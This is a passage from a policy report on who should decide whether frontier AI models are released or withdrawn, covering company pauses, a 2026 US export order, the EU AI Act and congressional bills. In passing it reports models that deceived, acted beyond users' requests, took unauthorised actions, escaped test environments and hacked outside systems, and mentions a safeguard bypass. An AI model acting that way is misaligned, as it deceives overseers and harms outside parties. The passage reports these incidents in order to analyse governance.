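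On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, from everyone because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI worked on these failings. The company planned to end the restriction with a better-behaved successor built on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. This is the clearest example of a company using its freedom against its own interest, since OpenAI gave up a scheduled launch on the eve of its developer conference.

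### The pause on release and the delay to training

On 30 November Amodei announced two decisions about future Claude models: a pause on the general release of new frontier models, and a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Some news reports confused the two and described a six-week delay to a release.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models require. Existing models stayed on sale, and Amodei's wording does not rule out a limited release of new ones to vetted users. The pause will end when the classifiers improve enough, but Amodei set no date. Anthropic had also delayed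 its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

The pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It could start pretraining on time and still withhold finished models from general release, or it could release those models before pretraining begins.

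Investors didn't react badly to either decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence that caution helps a company financially, and in September Jackson saw signs that talk of unsafe models was worrying investors.

### Safety frameworks, and how a company can rewrite them

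Both companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model counts as "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

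In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company began securing its research environments and monitoring more of its models' written reasoning. By late September it had released GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start using them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when outsiders get access. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and the High and Critical thresholds, which describe what a model can do, would not obviously have required that decision on their own.

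In the 2023 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the policy one of the few existing constraints on any AI company, and reported critics' fear that companies would abandon such policies when they mattered most. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the replacement commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. TBPN Digest (2026), a news summary, describes the change more starkly, saying that Anthropic may release a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparably risky one.

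An Anthropic spokeswoman said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that talk of safety had made little headway in Washington. This defence is awkward for anyone who wants companies to decide, because Anthropic was in effect saying that it could not keep its strictest rule when the government had not imposed similar rules on everyone.

Anthropic's decisions about general release still depend heavily on classifiers, as they did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. If the classifiers on a model like Opus 5.5 fail, an ordinary customer could have more hacking ability than Anthropic previously reserved for those organisations, which makes the November pause understandable.

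Published rules are a poor guide to what a company will do, because it may do more or less than they require. Anthropic had argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. But Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. The pretraining delay also resembles what the old pledge might have required. No court could have enforced that pledge, but it gave outsiders a clear standard to hold the company to. The only standard for the November pause is the one Anthropic believes is right, and Anthropic can revise it.

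### Rivals and favoured partners

A company that holds back alone can't stop its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. Safeguards kept the public from getting all of that ability. Still, Anthropic's partners had only a few weeks before a rival offered something similar. That is long enough to fix some known flaws, and Willison thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

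The pretraining delay has the same weakness. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. Both can be right, since Amodei was describing the effect on Anthropic's position and Lifland the benefit to everyone else, and one company can give up a large part of its lead without postponing dangerous capabilities by much.

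Amodei's answer to the problem of rivals is a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of behaviour Amodei hopes for, but OpenAI had its own reasons, as its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Jackson doubts that trailing companies such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta would be as careful, because they have the most to gain from a leader's delay.

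Limited release also lets a company choose who gets a head start. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, was also a Glasswing partner. OpenAI quoted Cisco and Intel, among other firms, in support of its May programme. Starting with such firms makes sense because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects millions of people who never use the model. But a small company's software can have equally dangerous flaws, and the company may find the security requirements harder to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened access. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for advanced abilities on several models, and OpenAI offers some maintainers of open-source software conditional access to a tool that finds and fixes flaws. Each company still writes the criteria and judges the applications, including those from its investors' competitors.

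### The Center for AI Safety statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Their main accusation is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

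The statement is about development more than release, but it is relevant to who should decide. If Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay near the front of the field, the company has a constant incentive to judge its own models safe enough. A long list of signatures does not prove that it has acted on that incentive. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

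Amodei answered much of this criticism in an essay of 30 November. He denied that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wrote that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Nolan presents this proposal as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns.

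Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. This weakens the claim that only the developer can know a model well. Anthropic has made the most public use of companies' freedom to decide on releases, but its head, Amodei, would limit that freedom. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he again asks for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, and wants that power to cover training and internal use too.

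### The antitrust suit

To avoid being undercut by rivals, AI companies could agree to hold back together, but US competition law makes this risky because competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

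The subscribers had plenty of such support to cite. Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. Frontier companies had also signed a joint letter on pacing. But the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, which public support for a slowdown does not establish. Companies that reach similar decisions separately have not necessarily made an agreement either. The suit should not threaten Anthropic's November pause or OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra if each company acted alone.

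Antitrust law threatens the next step, an agreement between two companies to withhold models above a certain level until their safeguards improve. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, a company can avoid antitrust risk only by deciding alone to withhold a model, which leaves it exposed to competition from any rival that releases its own.

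## The view that the government must be able to stop a release at once

Some people want the government to be able to take a model off the market immediately, without first writing a rule or holding a hearing. They accept that officials will sometimes be wrong, because a model can return after a mistaken shutdown but nobody can undo a successful attack. The Trump administration never published a full case for this power, so the argument comes mostly from officials' defence of the June order against Anthropic.

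### The administration's account of the June order

The day after the order, Sacks wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" (the US government) had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Rozenshtein quotes him likening what the bypass unlocked to a working "cyber weapon" and saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks treated the restriction somewhat like a product recall. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" and wanted the government to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

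Other officials were angrier about how Anthropic had behaved. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and says its conduct destroyed trust. The official claims the company said during Friday's calls that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order of 2 June, which may explain why its reaction angered them so much.

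The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to repair the model. The source close to the company says Anthropic never refused, and that officials at first asked only for a shutdown. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier before the 90-minute deadline, so the only way to comply with "fix or pull" that afternoon was to pull the model. Anthropic refused to do that. Officials could have heard this as a refusal to do anything, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing a repair.

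Lutnick gave another reason in the order itself, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fits with Sacks's account, since weak safeguards matter more if a hostile intelligence service can exploit them. But a ban on foreign users is an odd remedy for a cyber weapon that an American criminal could also use. The order probably relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, so Lutnick may have described the danger in terms that fit his legal powers.

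Lutnick's tone later softened. He withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In September he told an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic", and explained, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

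### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose officials are warned that any subscriber can get a model to write dangerous attack code. If the warning is right and they wait a month, hostile users may collect a month's worth of working attacks that a later shutdown can't take back. If the warning is wrong and they shut the model down the next day, customers lose it for a few weeks. When the possible harm is a hundred times the harm of a needless shutdown, even a 2% chance that the warning is right justifies acting.

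The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify stopping almost any capable model, because the probability of a harm hardly matters if an official imagines a large enough one. Someone therefore has to set a standard for how strong the evidence must be, and the government had not published one in June.

A shutdown can also do lasting harm. The order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find security flaws in their own systems, and Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. If an attacker exploited one of those flaws in the meantime, restoring the model two weeks later would not have undone the damage.

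### Evidence that officials may have to keep secret

Officials may know something that they cannot publish without exposing a source. This may have happened in June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. If that was true, waiting for a public process could have been harmful. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

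On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that the authorities had not identified specific concerns. Lutnick did name the users he feared, so the complaint that he gave no reason at all is too strong. But a company that knows only who might exploit its model cannot repair a flaw or show that a report is mistaken.

The need for secrecy does not rule out telling the company, and it is a better reason for a closed hearing than for no hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that a Pentagon agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If that clearance was still valid in June, officials could have shown classified evidence to cleared staff that same afternoon.

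### The chip letters as a precedent

An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a draft, collecting comments and issuing a final text, which can take months. A seller who sees the draft can rush out shipments before the rule takes effect. "Is informed" letters avoid both problems because they take effect at once. Supporters of the June order can cite the 2022 letters that BIS used to stop sales of advanced chips to China, one company at a time and without public comment.

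The precedent supports the speed of the June order better than its scope. A chipmaker that could no longer sell a chip to China could still sell it to American customers. Lutnick's letter covered allies as well as adversaries, and in practice Anthropic lost its American customers too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to control both AI models and the provision of access to them. Whether the law allows this is a separate dispute.

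The chip letters also led to a public rule. In Anthropic's case the department withdrew the controls without issuing one, so other developers had to guess what might prompt a similar letter to them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions, if any" his department was drawing among advanced models.

Few people checked the decision before Lutnick signed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had no formal hearing. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the government had published no criteria beforehand or set no date for a hearing afterwards.

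### Who judges the company's product

Sacks's charge that Anthropic put its consumer model ahead of safety rests on an ordinary conflict of interest. On 12 June Amodei was judging how serious a flaw was in a product his company had launched three days earlier. He had an incentive to call the flaw narrow, whether or not it was. If the government needed the company's agreement before acting, it could not rely on being able to stop a release in an emergency.

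But someone with a conflict of interest can still be right. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. The technical dispute is a separate matter, but an outside expert could have given officials a second opinion within hours, so they did not have to choose between trusting Amodei and trusting Amazon.

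The power may also change what companies tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open about their models. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and still received the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not defy the White House. Supporters of an emergency power might welcome that, because companies would take informal warnings seriously and the government would rarely need to issue an order. But companies would also give in to bad requests, and the public might never hear of them.

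### Why the government left other models alone

The order applied to one company. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control models with comparable cyber abilities. Even Amazon's Jassy, who raised the alarm, told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

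An administration official addressed this, telling Axios that other models did not exceed the level Mythos had set and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration before release. That criterion is at least consistent. It also answers part of Anthropic's argument, because a bypass that finds only minor flaws in a demonstration may be more dangerous on a stronger model.

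In spring, GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. Mythos 5 may have been well ahead of both, but the official gave no test or score to show where the threshold lay, so a rival could not have used this criterion to work out whether its next model would need clearance. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials did apply something like this criterion to another company.

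### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The charge of unequal treatment was more credible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

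On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. As of September, no other American company had received the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

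Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin also found that officials had not shown any urgency that would excuse skipping a hearing. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. She threw out the label under one statute, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

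On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label issued under the other statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also found Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. This label still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the work it covers.

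Both cases remain unsettled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree. In California, the government's appeal against an earlier injunction was still pending in October. Neither court has ruled on the June export order, but their disagreement matters for any emergency power. Lin, in California, examined whether there was a real emergency, while the Washington majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

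### The suspicion of a political motive

Hegseth encouraged people to connect the two disputes. After the export order, he wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", referring to the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out "forever". Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

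Several facts suggest that the order was not a planned punishment. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Hegseth's department did not issue the order. A week later, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days, whereas the Pentagon has defended its label for months. The government also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit its new model.

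The quick reversal does not rule out a plan to punish Anthropic, because a government that wanted to teach a company obedience could also stop once the company had obeyed. Lutnick's remark that Anthropic was "back on the right side" hints at that motive. Fortune (2026) reports that he also described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean safeguards or something broader. Still, a hasty response to Amazon's warning, made worse by months of bad relations, explains the known facts better than a plan to punish the company.

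Distrust played a part in both disputes. At a May hearing on the Pentagon label, the government's lawyer suggested that trust was the main issue and said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The official who spoke to Fox Business about Fable 5 also complained of lost trust. An official can reasonably distrust a company that dismisses a security warning, but may also distrust one because it criticises the government. When the government issues an order without publishing its evidence or stating a standard, outsiders have little way to tell which kind of distrust led to it.

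## The view that only a statute with standards and appeal should force a withdrawal

Some people would let the government force a company to withdraw a model, but only under a law that Congress or a parliament has already passed. The law would have to name the test a model must fail, the evidence officials need, the official who decides and the court that hears an appeal. A company that suspected officials of acting on a grudge, as Anthropic had some reason to in June, could then ask a judge whether the order complied with the law. The European Union has a law of roughly this kind, and three serious bills are before the US Congress.

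### Amodei's proposal and Rozenshtein's case for Congress

Amodei published his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June, two days before the export order. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called Mythos the "emblematic example" of how frontier models threaten national security and asked for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". The same day, Anthropic published a policy framework for models that could help people build biological weapons, pose major cybersecurity threats, behave in ways nobody controls or carry out dangerous automated research. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government "should have the legal authority to block or deter" the deployment of such a model.

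Under this proposal, an outside tester examines the model first, and officials act on the result. Rozenshtein quotes Amodei's condition that the model be found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". In June the officials had Amazon's report but no independent assessment.

Anthropic has also called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear", but the proposal leaves open the hardest part, which is how likely or how large a harm must be to count as "unacceptable" and make a model fail. Sacks and Amodei could both have accepted that word on 12 June and still disagreed about Fable 5.

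Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. He describes the June order as a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. The Commerce Department could publish its own criteria faster than Congress could pass a law, but a later secretary could drop them just as quickly. Officials cannot repeal a statute, and a court can hold them to it.

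### The European Commission's powers, in order

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

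The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it request documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

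Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems generally. A withdrawal stops a system from reaching the market, and a recall takes it back from users or disables it. The provider of a hosted model could do either by no longer answering requests from the EU.

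The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. For a withdrawal, the article sets only the general test that the measure be necessary and appropriate. So the European law is clear about who decides and in what order, but it gives little guidance on how dangerous a model must be before it has to be withdrawn.

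A provider risks a fine under Article 101 if it ignores a requested measure, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department did something similar in the second half of June, except that Fable 5 was already offline and no law defined a sufficient offer.

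### What a provider can contest in Europe

Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

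Before fining a provider, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. A provider that wins in court may therefore still lose months of European sales.

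### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon test these procedures. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

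Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The same paragraph keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, but an accidental escape fits that category poorly. Although the agents reached real companies, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

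The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if all of a company's laboratory work were exempt. A company testing a model it already sells in Europe also can't easily claim that the work came before the model reached the market. The exemption therefore looks strong for a model that no customer has used, but weak for one on general release.

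This dispute matters little for withdrawal, because a company can withdraw only a model that customers already have. It matters before release, when a model can do damage from inside the company that built it. The American bills deal more directly with the period before release.

### Three bills before Congress

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Lori Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Rep. Jay Obernolte had put forward in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

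| Bill | What keeps a model off the market | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A government order against a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary on an unacceptably dangerous model | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

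Unlike the other two, MONITOR keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so a slow or understaffed regulator blocks releases without making a decision. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company could normally challenge a refusal in federal court under the general law on agency decisions, but a delay is harder to challenge.

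SAFE would regulate companies' internal work most extensively. Its evaluators would test models before the developer's own staff used them, and the regulator could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" along with "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

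### How the July FRONTIER Act would block a model

The most detailed blocking power is in the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan. It allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Trahan's revision keeps a power to block, though not necessarily every step in the July text.

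The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also lists three qualifying causes: help "not otherwise publicly available" with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. He would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this, which he would have to explain in writing. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. It would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the deadline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. It could apply only to some users, or only while a particular safeguard was missing.

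The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with new findings. Anyone who broke an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully.

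This is far more than Anthropic got in June, but the appeal is weaker than it looks. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department would review its own order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves close technical judgements with the department.

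The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue at once over an order that bypassed it. The weak point is the word "because", since a secretary who gave a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, could argue that the rule did not apply to him. The company would then have to prove his real reason.

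### Anthropic's draft and the option of a court order first

In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

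Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not be similarly instructed to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, and expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

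In June, Amodei wanted the government to act on a third party's assessment, but the October draft would have required officials to build a separate case. A judge without technical staff would then have had to reassess how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic's experience with the administration explains why it wanted a judge to rule first, but the protection this gave the company would also have made justified orders much harder to get. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

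### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the state stop a release. Both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for violations. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

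Even the reporting duties would probably not have covered the bypass that Amazon, a business partner, found in testing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally limit critical safety incidents to those that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

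A state might still ask a court to restrict a model under the state's general laws. Anthropic's draft would have stopped state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and Calvin thinks it would have left less room for such requests than existing law does. The three December bills leave states free to go further, so a state could create its own power to block models. A company might one day have to satisfy several authorities with different tests.

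### Slow laws and tests that do not exist yet

Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

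A statute that takes years to pass can still work quickly in an emergency once it exists. A provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act would bind a company as soon as it arrived, as the export letter did. The delay in passing a statute is a reason to worry about the period before Congress acts, and it gives officials an excuse to stretch older laws until then.

The lack of reliable tests is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". SAFE's binding standards would face the same problem, which may be one reason for the 18-month wait. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring the Secretary to apply published methods if any exist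 and letting him act without them if none do. He could therefore use the power before reliable tests exist, but the first orders would rest largely on his judgement.

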